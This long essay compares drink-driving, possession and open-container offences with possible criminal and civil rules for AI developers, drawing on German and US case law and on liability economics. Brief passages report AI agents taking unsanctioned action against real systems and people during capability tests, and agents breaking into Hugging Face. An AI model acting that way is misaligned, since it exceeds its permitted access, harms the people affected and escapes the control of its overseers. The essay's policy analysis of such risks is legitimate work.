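# Separate offences for possession, impaired operation and open containers: alcohol and driving law as a model for regulating AI

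## How alcohol and driving law splits one danger into several offences

Most legal systems divide their rules on alcohol and driving into several offences. They limit who may buy and possess alcohol, and they ban driving while impaired. Most US states also forbid an opened bottle of alcohol in a moving car, even when the driver is sober. If a driver endangers or kills somebody, general criminal law applies, through offences such as assault and manslaughter that are not specific to any technology.

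Lawmakers face a similar drafting problem with AI. A model can have a dangerous capability, meaning something it can do if someone tries to make it, while its safeguards (training, filters, monitoring, access limits and isolation) keep that capability from hurting anyone. A legislature could forbid the capability, forbid running the model without adequate safeguards, or prosecute harm after it happens. The alcohol offences are a precedent for doing several of these at once. Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme of this kind for AI, though people have argued for parts of it and some legislatures have enacted parts.

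### One evening, from the shop to the crash

Suppose a 20-year-old buys a six-pack of beer in a typical US state. The drinking age is 21, so she has committed a possession offence, which requires only that a person knowingly has control of a forbidden thing. The prosecution does not have to prove that she opened a can or meant to, and it does not matter whether she owns a car.

Next door, a 45-year-old man is drinking his second bottle of wine on the sofa. He may well be drunker than anyone else in this story, but he has committed no offence, because he is an adult and is staying at home.

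A woman who drives home sober from a dinner party with a half-finished bottle on the passenger seat has broken the open-container rule. The rule bans a combination of two things that are lawful separately. She could lawfully keep the bottle on her kitchen table, or usually in the boot of the car, and she could lawfully drive without it. The prosecution need not prove that she drank any of it or drove badly.

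A driver with a blood alcohol level above 0.08% commits the impaired-operation offence, which is running a dangerous machine while the capacity to control it is below a required level. The 0.08% threshold is a per se limit, meaning that exceeding it is enough to establish guilt. The prosecution need not show that the driver drove badly, so he can be convicted even if he kept to his lane on an empty road.

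Then he swerves towards a pedestrian, who jumps clear. A prosecutor can now charge him under general criminal law with reckless endangerment, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk of death or serious injury to others. This takes more proof, because the prosecution must establish both the risk and the driver's awareness of it. It does not have to prove an injury. It does not have to prove alcohol use either, since the same charge would apply to someone who throws bricks off a bridge.

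If the pedestrian dies, the charge is manslaughter or the state's version of vehicular homicide. The prosecution must prove that the driver caused the death with a blameworthy state of mind, but not that he meant to kill anyone.

### Acts, mental states and kinds of danger

Most of these offences combine an act with a mental state. The act is what the person did, failed to do or had under their control. The mental state is what they intended, knew or ought to have noticed. Lawyers usually rank mental states from intention through knowledge and recklessness (seeing a risk and taking it anyway) down to negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen).

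Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove the act but not the defendant's state of mind, so a driver who sincerely believed he was under the limit is still guilty. Strict liability is easily confused with a per se limit, which means that the prosecution does not have to prove impairment. A legislature could combine a per se limit with any mental state requirement.

Continental European law also distinguishes between abstract and concrete endangerment offences. An abstract endangerment offence forbids conduct that is typically dangerous, without requiring proof that it endangered anyone in the particular case. A concrete endangerment offence requires proof of actual danger. In the evening described above, the open-container rule and the blood alcohol limit are both abstract, while the charge for the swerve is much closer to concrete.

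### The German ladder

German law is the clearest written example because the Criminal Code puts each step in its own section. Section 316 covers driving in traffic while unfit to drive safely because of alcohol or another intoxicant. Section 315c applies when that conduct, or one of a list of gross traffic violations such as reckless overtaking, actually endangers someone. Section 222 covers causing a death by negligence, whether or not a car was involved.

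| Section | What the prosecution must prove about danger or harm | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | Nothing beyond the driver's unfitness | Intention or negligence | 1 year in prison or a fine |
| 315c(3) | Actual danger to another person's life or limb, or to another's property of significant value | Negligence about the danger | 2 years or a fine |
| 315c(1) | The same actual danger | Intention, covering the danger too | 5 years or a fine |
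| 229 | Bodily harm to another person | Negligence | 3 years or a fine |
| 222 | Another person's death | Negligence | 5 years or a fine |

The penalties depend on the offender's mental state as well as the result, so deliberately endangering someone carries the same maximum as negligently killing someone.

None of these offences imposes strict liability, so a driver who acted neither intentionally nor negligently is not guilty of any of them. Hefendehl explains in *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte* that German criminal law punishes only intentional conduct unless a section expressly extends to negligence, and he lists sections 222, 229, 315c and 316 among those that do.

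In teaching notes for the University of Freiburg, Kunovic, Schäfer and Thomas (2024) classify section 316 as an abstract endangerment offence, unlike section 315c. Rath, in *Straßenverkehrsdelikte*, agrees but adds a second label, roughly "concrete dangerousness", meaning that the driver has created a situation that he can no longer control and that could readily lead to danger or injury. The second label is useful to a drafter because "abstract" describes the danger to other people, and the prosecution still has to prove that this particular driver was unfit.

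Section 315c is much harder to prove. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, requires a "near-accident". Under the test as restated in BGH (2025), the conduct must have gone beyond latent danger and created a critical situation in which only chance decided whether a particular person or thing was harmed. An uninvolved observer would think that things had only just turned out all right. BGH (2012) applied the same test to a drink-driving charge, so drunkenness at the wheel does not by itself prove actual danger.

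Trial courts quite often seem to get this wrong. In the 2025 case, the lower court found that the defendant's passenger was at serious physical risk but did not establish why. It also did not show danger to any property worth more than €750, the threshold for "significant value". The higher court pointed out these missing findings and discontinued that count at the federal prosecutor's request.

The facts in BGH (2023) were more alarming. A driver fled from the police for more than 60 km along a motorway, much of it at over 200 km/h. At roadworks with a limit of 80 km/h, he used the hard shoulder to pass slow traffic at 160 km/h, braked, and cut in so abruptly that another car had to brake hard to avoid him. The court still struck out the section 315c conviction because the trial judgment did not give the distances between the cars, their speeds when he cut in, or how hard the other car had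 braked.

The driver's convictions for illegal racing and driving without a licence stood, as did his sentence of one year and two months for the episode, though the ban on obtaining a licence was cut from three years to six months. The racing conviction was partly about endangerment, and the chase had ended with him hitting a lorry's trailer, but driving without a licence requires no proof of danger. In a drink-driving case the equivalent fallback is section 316, which applies unless section 315a (its counterpart for rail, ships and aircraft) or section 315c already covers the offence. Prosecutors can therefore pursue the more serious charge without losing the lesser one, and the driver is not punished twice for the same drunken journey.

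Causation can also separate the steps. Teaching material from the University of Bonn describes a Bavarian appeal about a drunk driver and a fatal crash. An expert had found that a sober driver could not have avoided the crash either, so the appeal court held that alcohol had not caused the danger to the passenger and rejected liability under section 315c. But it held the driver guilty of negligent killing under section 222, because someone with slowed reactions must at least lower his speed to match them, and he had not.

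The reasoning is a little odd, because the law did not permit him to drive at any speed. Still, it means for drafters that each offence needs its own causal link, and that a defendant can be innocent of endangerment, a mid-level offence, while guilty of the killing, the most serious one.

Another section covers people too drunk to be criminally responsible. They cannot be guilty of the act itself, so the Code punishes them for getting into that state, deliberately or negligently, if they then commit an unlawful act. The maximum sentence is five years, or the maximum for the underlying offence if that is lower. The section is meant for extreme cases. In the worked exercise by Kunovic and colleagues, a blood alcohol level of 1.0 per mille (0.10%) is not enough even for diminished responsibility.

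### What separation buys

Most possession of alcohol stays lawful. Drinking at home is far more common than drunk driving, and a law that tried to stop drunk driving by controlling alcohol alone would have to take it away from everyone who drinks at home. Because drunk driving is a separate offence, the possession rule can be narrow and focus on people the legislature thinks should not have alcohol at all.

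Each offence can also have proof requirements and a penalty that suit it. Section 316 is comparatively easy to prove and carries at most a year. Section 315c requires proof of the distances and the braking, and carries up to five years. With only one offence, a legislature would have to choose between punishing severely on thin evidence and requiring proof that the motorway case lacked.

Perhaps the largest gain is that section 316 lets the police stop an unfit driver, and a court convict, before there is a near-accident to measure. But section 316 has no clause on attempts, so a drunk person who is looking for the car keys has not yet committed an offence under it.

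Abstract offences punish people who would have got home safely, and most drunk journeys presumably do end safely. The low maximum penalty partly answers this objection. A legislature can also exempt harmless cases, as the German Code does for hazardous waste when the quantity is so small that harmful effects are obviously out of the question. Section 316 has no such exemption, so driving on an empty road is no defence.

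The same Code takes a layered approach to nuclear fuel. Storing it without the required permit carries up to five years, and prosecutors need not prove any plan to use it. Procuring the fuel in preparation for a particular nuclear explosion carries one to ten years. Setting out to cause the explosion, and thereby endangering people, carries at least five years, or at least ten if the offender causes a death through at least recklessness. The big difference from alcohol is that ordinary adults may not keep nuclear fuel at home.

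### Three kinds of AI prohibition

For AI, the question is which of these steps a legislature needs, and what exactly each should forbid. Existing rules give some idea of where lawmakers have started. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, collected provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and sorted the prohibitions by target:

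- A capability prohibition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Enforcing it implies testing in advance.
- A use prohibition concerns a specific application or setting, regardless of capability. Enforcing it implies policing conduct.
- An outcome prohibition concerns a specified harmful result, regardless of design or intent. Enforcing it implies incident reporting and liability.

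In these terms, the ban on drink-driving is a use prohibition and the ban on manslaughter is an outcome prohibition. The rule against a 20-year-old having beer is a looser match for a capability prohibition, because it depends on who has the beer, whereas a capability prohibition would apply to anyone who had the system. The permit rule for nuclear fuel is probably a closer match.

The open-container rule does not fit any of the three very well. It depends on a hazardous thing and a setting together, while the definitions of capability and use prohibitions each leave one of those out. This could matter for AI testing. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 disclosures by two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests.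 The Institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. Testing a capable model is lawful, and so is giving software access to real systems, but doing both at once is at least a candidate for an open-container rule.

The sample covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. As of 30 July 2026, it contained 127 prohibitions, of which 90 addressed a use (what an actor does with a system), 24 a capability (what a system can do) and 13 an outcome. About half of the use rules were binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability rules. Most of the capability rules came from the United Arab Emirates (ten), Australia (six) and India (three).

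The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and warn against generalising from them. They left out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, as well as defence and national security law. They made one record per section of a legal text, so the counts show where lawmakers have written a lot but give little indication of how much any rule requires.

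Schwab and colleagues conclude from this imbalance that developers can test a capability before release, but authorities can enforce a rule on use or outcome only after misconduct or harm. In their abstract, they go further and write that "enforcement waits on harm". Alcohol law suggests that this is too strong. Drink-driving is a use offence, so the police have to wait until someone drives, but they enforce it every night against drivers who have hurt nobody.

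This is possible because the law sets a limit that an officer can measure at the roadside. The AI rules in the sample have very little like this. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no means of detection. No prohibition in the dataset defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so none has an equivalent of the 0.08% limit.

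## Finding what general criminal law already covers

Anyone drafting AI offences should first find out what is already a crime, since a new offence is mostly useful for conduct that existing offences don't cover. In the United States, reckless endangerment is the main general offence for dangerous conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. Many states took their version from section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics.

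### The elements of reckless endangerment

Under section 211.2, the prosecution has to prove that:

- The defendant engaged in some conduct, of almost any kind.
- The conduct placed another person in danger, or may have done so.
- The danger was of death or serious bodily injury, which means an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of some bodily function. Damage to property does not count, however expensive it is.
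- The defendant was reckless. Besides consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, he must have deviated grossly from what a law-abiding person would have done in his situation.

The offence is a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison under the Code. Pennsylvania copied the wording almost exactly but allows two years.

The Code presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, but not when someone drives drunk. In *Commonwealth v. Mastromatteo* (1998), Pennsylvania's Superior Court held that driving under the influence is not reckless by itself, and that the prosecution must also show tangible signs of unsafe driving. A drunk driver who keeps to his lane is therefore guilty of drink-driving but probably not of endangerment. German courts apply a similar but stricter near-accident test.

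Awareness is hard to prove against drunk people, who are bad at noticing risks. Under section 2.08 of the Code, if a driver got drunk by choice and missed a risk that he would have noticed sober, his unawareness does not excuse him.

### When a death becomes murder

If somebody dies, recklessness supports a much heavier charge. Under the Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life.

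California reached a similar result for a drunk driver in *People v. Watson* (1981). After drinking beer in a bar, Robert Watson drove through a red light, skidded to a halt to avoid another car, and sped off. At a later junction he hit a second car at about 70 mph in a 35 mph zone, killing the driver and her six-year-old daughter. Half an hour later his blood alcohol level was 0.23%. The trial court dismissed the murder counts and left only vehicular manslaughter. The state Supreme Court reinstated the murder counts, which established that prosecutors could take such a case to trial as murder but did not decide whether Watson was guilty.

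Murder required that Watson himself knew he was endangering life and went ahead anyway, whereas manslaughter by gross negligence required only that a reasonable person would have seen the risk. The court thought there was enough evidence that he did know and went ahead. He had driven to the bar, so he must have expected to drive home. He had just had a near miss, and his hard braking before the fatal collision suggested that he understood the danger he had created.

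California has since made this sort of evidence easier to produce by requiring courts to warn anyone convicted of drink-driving that they could be charged with murder if they drive drunk again and kill someone. The prosecutor in a later case can cite the warning to show that the driver knew the risk. A legislature could do the same for AI by having a regulator formally notify a developer when its model has a lethal capability. The developer would then find it hard to deny knowing about it.

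The principle also applies outside driving. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, describes *People v. Knoller*, another California case. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs with a history of violence. In about 30 incidents, they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder.

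The courts then disagreed about what she had to know. The trial judge required awareness of a high probability of death and ordered a new trial on that count. The Court of Appeal thought that disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. The state Supreme Court required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. A powerful animal that its owner knows she cannot restrain is perhaps a better comparison for an AI agent than a car.

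### An AI developer under the same test

Suppose a company's leaders think the system they are building could cause human extinction. They do not want this to happen, and they tell nobody outside the company. Have they already committed a crime?

Federal criminal law probably does not cover a company that keeps quiet about a risk and hopes no harm results. Congress has never enacted a general reckless endangerment offence. The federal definition of domestic terrorism includes acts dangerous to human life, but only if they already violate criminal law and appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians or a government. Such a company's conduct does not meet that definition. A prosecutor would have to turn to state law and establish each element of an offence there.

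The Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. Roughly 12,000 people a year die in US crashes involving a drunk driver, and surveys suggest over 100 million drunk journeys a year, so a single journey carries perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of a death. A developer that conceded a 1% chance of killing even one person would be admitting a risk about a hundred times larger. But the road figure comes from counting crashes, and there is no comparable count of escaped AI systems that killed people. Estimates of the AI risk therefore rest on judgement and vary enormously, so the defence could easily find an expert whose estimate is low.

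The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that named extinction from AI as a risk, but I doubt that a jury would find this enough to prove conscious disregard. Knoller's conviction depended on what she knew about those particular dogs, and general knowledge that big dogs can bite would not have been enough.

A prosecutor would want the equivalent for a particular model, such as a failed evaluation, an engineer's memo, or an earlier escape like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

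An executive who honestly believes that the safeguards have reduced the risk to almost nothing also has a defence, even if the belief is foolish, because he is not consciously disregarding the risk. Under section 2.08 of the Code, a driver who drinks until he cannot see the risk is still reckless, but the Code has no equivalent rule for companies that stay ignorant by choice. A developer that never runs the test may therefore not be reckless, because it may not know of the risk. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of incriminating facts, but they must show that the company suspected something. This seems to be the largest gap in the general law, and it gives companies a reason not to test.

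Most prosecutions would probably fail on the question of justification. A drunk driver rarely has a good reason for his journey, but a developer can point to medical research, millions of satisfied users, and the argument that a less careful competitor would build the same thing anyway. A jury might reject these justifications if the risk were extinction, but it would have to weigh the whole value of the technology to decide a single misdemeanour charge.

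The danger must also be identifiable, even if the particular victims are not. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a New York man tried to kill himself by filling his flat with gas, and the explosion damaged neighbouring flats. New York's highest court upheld liability for the lesser degree of reckless endangerment, although he had no particular neighbour in mind. How gas explodes is widely understood, but with an AI system the prosecution would have to explain how a model on a company's servers would get past its safeguards, what it would do next and how people would die. US criminal courts are most comfortable with dangers that resemble something that has already killed people, and lawyers could spend years disputing what an AI system resembles.

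The record with other technologies is discouraging for prosecutors. Just Security recounts Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The state argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put costs first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. General criminal law applies to technology companies in principle, but in practice it may be more likely to reach the person operating the technology.

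### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to apply general criminal law to an AI developer relies on aiding and abetting rather than endangerment. In April 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, and Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

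But ChatGPT is not a person, so the state needs to show that a human or company is guilty. It subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users' threats, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and its organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. These documents would help show who was responsible for what, and perhaps what they knew.

Knowing about a crime is unlikely to be enough to make someone an accomplice, because accomplices generally have to intend that the crime succeed. Just Security compares two federal cases to show how prosecutors try to prove this intent. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements and coached customers on getting them past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials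 warned it about them, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

OpenAI looks more like FedEx, because it offers the same chatbot to everyone and most people use it lawfully. The state's best reply is that a chatbot can give a particular criminal detailed advice, which a parcel service does not. But no employee chose to give that advice. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues, in a separate civil suit over the shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman was planning.

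The investigation was still open in June 2026, when the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a civil suit against OpenAI alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the investigation as a probe into possible criminal charges. Nobody seems to have announced a charge since.

Uthmeier has also tried other routes. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports his September plan for laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. The plan is only weak evidence that existing law is hard to use, because attorneys general also announce new laws for other reasons. Later that month he asked a state court for a temporary injunction in the civil case. Stan's *Stop calling it safe*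 (2026) explains that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving the company's agents. Such an injunction would apply before any further harm, which the aiding and abetting theory cannot do.

### The case for stopping here

A legislature could decide to leave the law unchanged. Dickinson (2026) gives a strong argument for doing so in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks people respond to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation tends to be worse than what it was meant to control. His examples include the printing press, lifts and deepfakes.

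He has three main objections to laws written for one technology. Legislators and regulators cannot gather the detailed, changing information that good rules require, so they have to guess where the technology is going. Large companies have more at stake than the public and can organise more easily, so they end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. And revising a rule is so slow and legally risky that agencies leave it in place after the technology has moved on.

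General law avoids much of this. Judges apply the same principles of fraud, negligence and homicide to everyone, and adjust them case by case based on real facts. As Dickinson puts it, "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." He does not rule out legislation, but thinks changes should be rare, modest and general.

These objections are especially strong for criminal offences, because a badly drafted one can send people to prison. For example, a possession offence that banned models above a fixed size could soon cover harmless hobbyists and miss small models that were much more dangerous. Reckless endangerment doesn't require a definition of AI, as most AI bills do.

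Alcohol law is a partial counterexample. From the beginning, prosecutors could charge drunk drivers who killed someone with manslaughter, but legislatures still decided they needed rules that applied before a crash. Those rules have aged reasonably well, perhaps because a blood alcohol limit concerns the driver's condition rather than the car's design.

Courts also need accidents to learn from if they are to develop the law case by case. They learned about dangerous cars through a great many accidents, each of which left survivors, witnesses and a functioning court. This works much less well for AI if the first serious accident could leave no one to learn from it.

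### When waiting for harm is a mistake

The economist Steven Shavell offered a more systematic test in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked when the threat of having to pay for harm would make people careful enough, and when the state should set safety requirements beforehand. The case for safety requirements is stronger if the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, if that party might escape being sued, or if the regulator knows more about the risk. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred.

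To illustrate the problem with assets, suppose a firm worth $10bn has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1,000bn of harm. A $1bn precaution would halve that chance.

The precaution costs $1bn and cuts the expected harm to society from $10bn to $5bn, so it is worth taking. But the firm can never lose more than its $10bn. Its expected loss falls from $100m to $50m, so it would be spending $1bn to save $50m. A firm that cared only about money would not take the precaution, even if the courts worked perfectly and every victim won.

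More generally, if a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of harm by *d*, society should want it when *d* times the harm is greater than *c*. The firm wants it when *d* times the smaller of the harm and its own assets is greater than *c*. With these figures, the firm would need assets of about $200bn before the threat of liability made the precaution worthwhile.

Some AI developers, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, are worth more than that and have a great deal to lose, so the argument does not apply equally to all developers. But much of a technology company's value is its share price, which would presumably collapse after a $1,000bn disaster, just when victims were seeking compensation. A harm large enough to kill most people would also exceed anyone's assets.

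Firms have even less reason to take precautions when they can escape being sued. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Where several companies trained, modified and deployed the model, the victim must also prove which of them caused the loss. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the $1bn precaution would save the firm in the example $25m.

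Shavell's test partly supports Dickinson on unequal knowledge. AI developers know far more about their models than legislators do, which is normally a reason to make developers pay for harm and let them choose the precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that courts can adapt more easily than regulators for this reason.

But the law affects how much developers find out about risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their own research could become evidence against them. Society relies heavily on these companies to discover the risks. He concludes that liability after the event is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that the government or independent experts need powers to check what developers are doing. Reckless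 endangerment has the same problem, because a company that has not looked for a risk is harder to convict.

### Checking inputs or waiting for outcomes

Donald Wittman, another economist, described the choice in *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes. A roadside breath test monitors an input, and a manslaughter trial monitors an outcome. Input monitoring checks many people who would never have hurt anyone, while outcome monitoring checks only the few who did, so the better choice depends partly on how much each costs.

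For ordinary driving, this comparison could go either way because there are so many drivers. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so inspecting all of them is fairly cheap. In the example, the precaution is worth $4bn to society after its own cost, so society would still be better off if a regulator spent anything less than $4bn making sure the firm took it.

Input monitoring also permits smaller penalties. The penalty has to be large enough to make the firm accept a net cost of about $0.95bn for taking the precaution. If an inspector has a 50% chance of catching the firm without it, a fine of a little over $1.9bn is enough, and the firm can pay that. If the chance is only 10%, the fine has to be about $9.5bn, which is nearly the firm's whole value. If the chance is lower still, fines alone stop working. Input monitoring therefore depends on the inspector being able to recognise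 a missing precaution, much as drink-driving law depends on the breath test.

Prison adds some deterrence, because executives can lose their liberty whatever the firm is worth. But a threat of prison after a catastrophe has to deter someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe will happen. Prosecutors could in theory charge reckless endangerment before a catastrophe, but they would have to prove both the risk and the defendant's awareness of it, which makes the offence difficult to use.

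### Strict civil liability

Some people would fix the existing system by making it easier to sue. Negligence is currently the default in US tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, so a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A company could already be liable in the example Van der Merwe and colleagues give, where its researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes through a flaw in their containment and damages millions of machines.

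Strict civil liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. US courts impose it for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they are reluctant to add to the list. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants them to treat some advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026, would do this by state statute.

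The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run (the figure is in brackets in the bill) and have a model capable of catastrophic harm. They would be liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1bn of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use the model's autonomous or unexpected behaviour as a defence. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model, and developers could not use contracts to shift the liability to their customers.

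The bill never defines "high-capability AI model", a term used in several clauses, including the one on releasing model weights. Its computing threshold is also the kind of number that Dickinson would expect to become outdated, although the bill combines it with a test of capability.

The bigger problem is the $10bn. Strict liability changes what the victims have to prove, but the firm still cannot pay more than it has. In fact, negligence gives this firm slightly better incentives, provided that courts would recognise the precaution as reasonable care:

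| Rule | Expected cost of harm without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving from the $1bn precaution | Assets needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost to society | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn | Not applicable |
| Strict liability | $0.1bn | $0.05bn | $0.05bn | About $200bn |
| Negligence | $0.1bn | $0 | $0.1bn | About $100bn |

Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if disaster follows, so it gains more from being careful. Neither rule comes close to making the firm spend $1bn. Negligence also requires a court to identify the right precaution, and with a new technology the court might well choose the wrong one or fail to find one. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for other reasons too, including that it takes account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. To make carelessness easier for victims to prove, he would let a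 case reach the jury without further evidence of it when a model does something closely analogous to a deliberate wrong.

To address insolvency, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. If a model causes a modest accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well, while the firm can still afford to.

This helps if there are enough warning accidents. Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of causing a $100m accident, which the precaution would halve, and that the court takes the firm's entire $10bn whenever one happens. The precaution then cuts the firm's expected payment from $2bn to $1bn, and the saving just about covers its cost. If accidents were rarer, the saving would be too small. The punitive part of the award would also be about 99 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme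 Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damage would be constitutional, so the firm would probably get most of its money back on appeal. The model bill does not help, because an accident of this size falls below its thresholds.

Making every developer in the chain liable is a better feature. If the $10bn firm had adapted a model from a company worth $500bn, the victims could sue the larger company, which would then have a reason to care about what it released. But if the firm had trained its own model from scratch, the victims would have no richer developer to sue. The state attorney general could ask for an injunction under the bill, but a developer breaches nothing until the catastrophe happens, so it is hard to see what a court would order it to stop doing.

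Compulsory insurance would come closer to solving the problem. If the 1% risk were annual, a fair premium for the full $1,000bn would be $10bn a year. The precaution would cut that to $5bn, saving the firm more than it spent on the precaution. If the firm could not afford even the lower premium, that would be a reason to doubt whether it should run the model. But no insurer is likely to offer that much cover, and the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. To require insurance, a legislature would have to forbid developers from operating without it. It would then be punishing conduct before any harm occurred, as it does with drunk drivers.

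## Drafting the possession offence

Endangerment charges and lawsuits usually come late, so a legislature may want an offence that applies to possessing a dangerous thing before anyone uses it. The two precedents in American alcohol law are the narrow rule for people under 21 and national Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933.

### What alcohol law lets people keep

The U.S. federal government sets a national drinking age through highway funding rather than a direct ban. *National minimum drinking age* (2023), section 158 of title 23 of the U.S. Code, cuts a state's federal highway money if the state lets people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public. The cut was 5% of certain funds in the first year and 10% after that, and it has been 8% since fiscal year 2012. Every state now complies.

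Congress was worried about young people who drove to a neighbouring state with a lower drinking age, drank there and then drove home. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the condition on federal highway funds and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

The federal condition covers possession only in public, which *23 C.F.R. Part 1208* defines as having alcohol for any reason on a street or highway or in a public place. The definition excludes possession for an established religious purpose, for medical treatment, in a private club, or as part of a lawful job with a licensed seller. It also excludes possession by a young person who is with a parent, spouse or guardian aged 21 or over. States do not have to ban drinking at home, though many go further than the condition requires.

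Maryland bans anyone under 21 from possessing alcohol but treats a violation as a civil matter, so the offender gets a citation and cannot go to prison. The state also lets the instructor of a college wine-making or hospitality course give alcohol to students aged 18 or over, provided the students spit it out. A possession offence for AI needs a similar exemption for testing.

Prohibition went much further, but it mostly did not punish drinkers. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting intoxicating liquor for drinking, but not possessing it. Congress banned possession in the Volstead Act, which put the amendment into effect, but exempted liquor that people kept at home for themselves, their families and their guests. Householders had to prove that they had acquired it lawfully. In 1930 the Supreme Court held that an ordinary customer committed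 no offence by buying liquor from a bootlegger.

The home exemption favoured anyone who could afford to fill a cellar before January 1920. States could be stricter, and Georgia banned possession outright. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought lawfully before the ban and kept in his house. The law was not retroactive, because it punished people for keeping liquor after the ban, not for buying it earlier. The same reasoning would let a legislature ban possession of model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, although recovering the copies would be harder.

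The Volstead Act also banned making, selling or possessing for sale any utensil, preparation or recipe advertised, designed or intended for making illegal liquor. Grape growers responded by selling concentrate, which turned into wine if left in a jug for a couple of months. A ban based on a product's purpose is hard to enforce when the product also has innocent uses, and AI models have many.

### Knowledge and control

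Possession in criminal law generally means knowledge plus control. Under the Model Penal Code, a person possesses something if he knowingly obtained it, or if he knew he controlled it for long enough that he could have gotten rid of it. He doesn't have to be holding it. If there is beer in a locked shed, anyone who has a key and knows about the beer possesses it, so two people can possess it at once.

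The concept of control applies fairly well to software. Somebody who downloads model weights to his own computer controls them, and so does a company that keeps them on rented servers. A person who types questions into a chatbot does not, because he cannot copy, alter or delete the model. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a man no longer possessed indecent images if he had deleted them and could not recover them. Somebody who deletes banned weights and cannot recover them himself should therefore no longer possess them, even if a forensic laboratory could restore the file.

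Knowledge is more difficult, because people can know that they have a file without knowing what it can do. Courts have disagreed about the same problem with weapons. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had an electric stun gun that they believed was a torch, and the Court of Appeal held that their mistake was no defence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), federal agents found that Harold Staples's rifle could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically when he used it. The US Supreme Court required the prosecution to prove that he knew it could.

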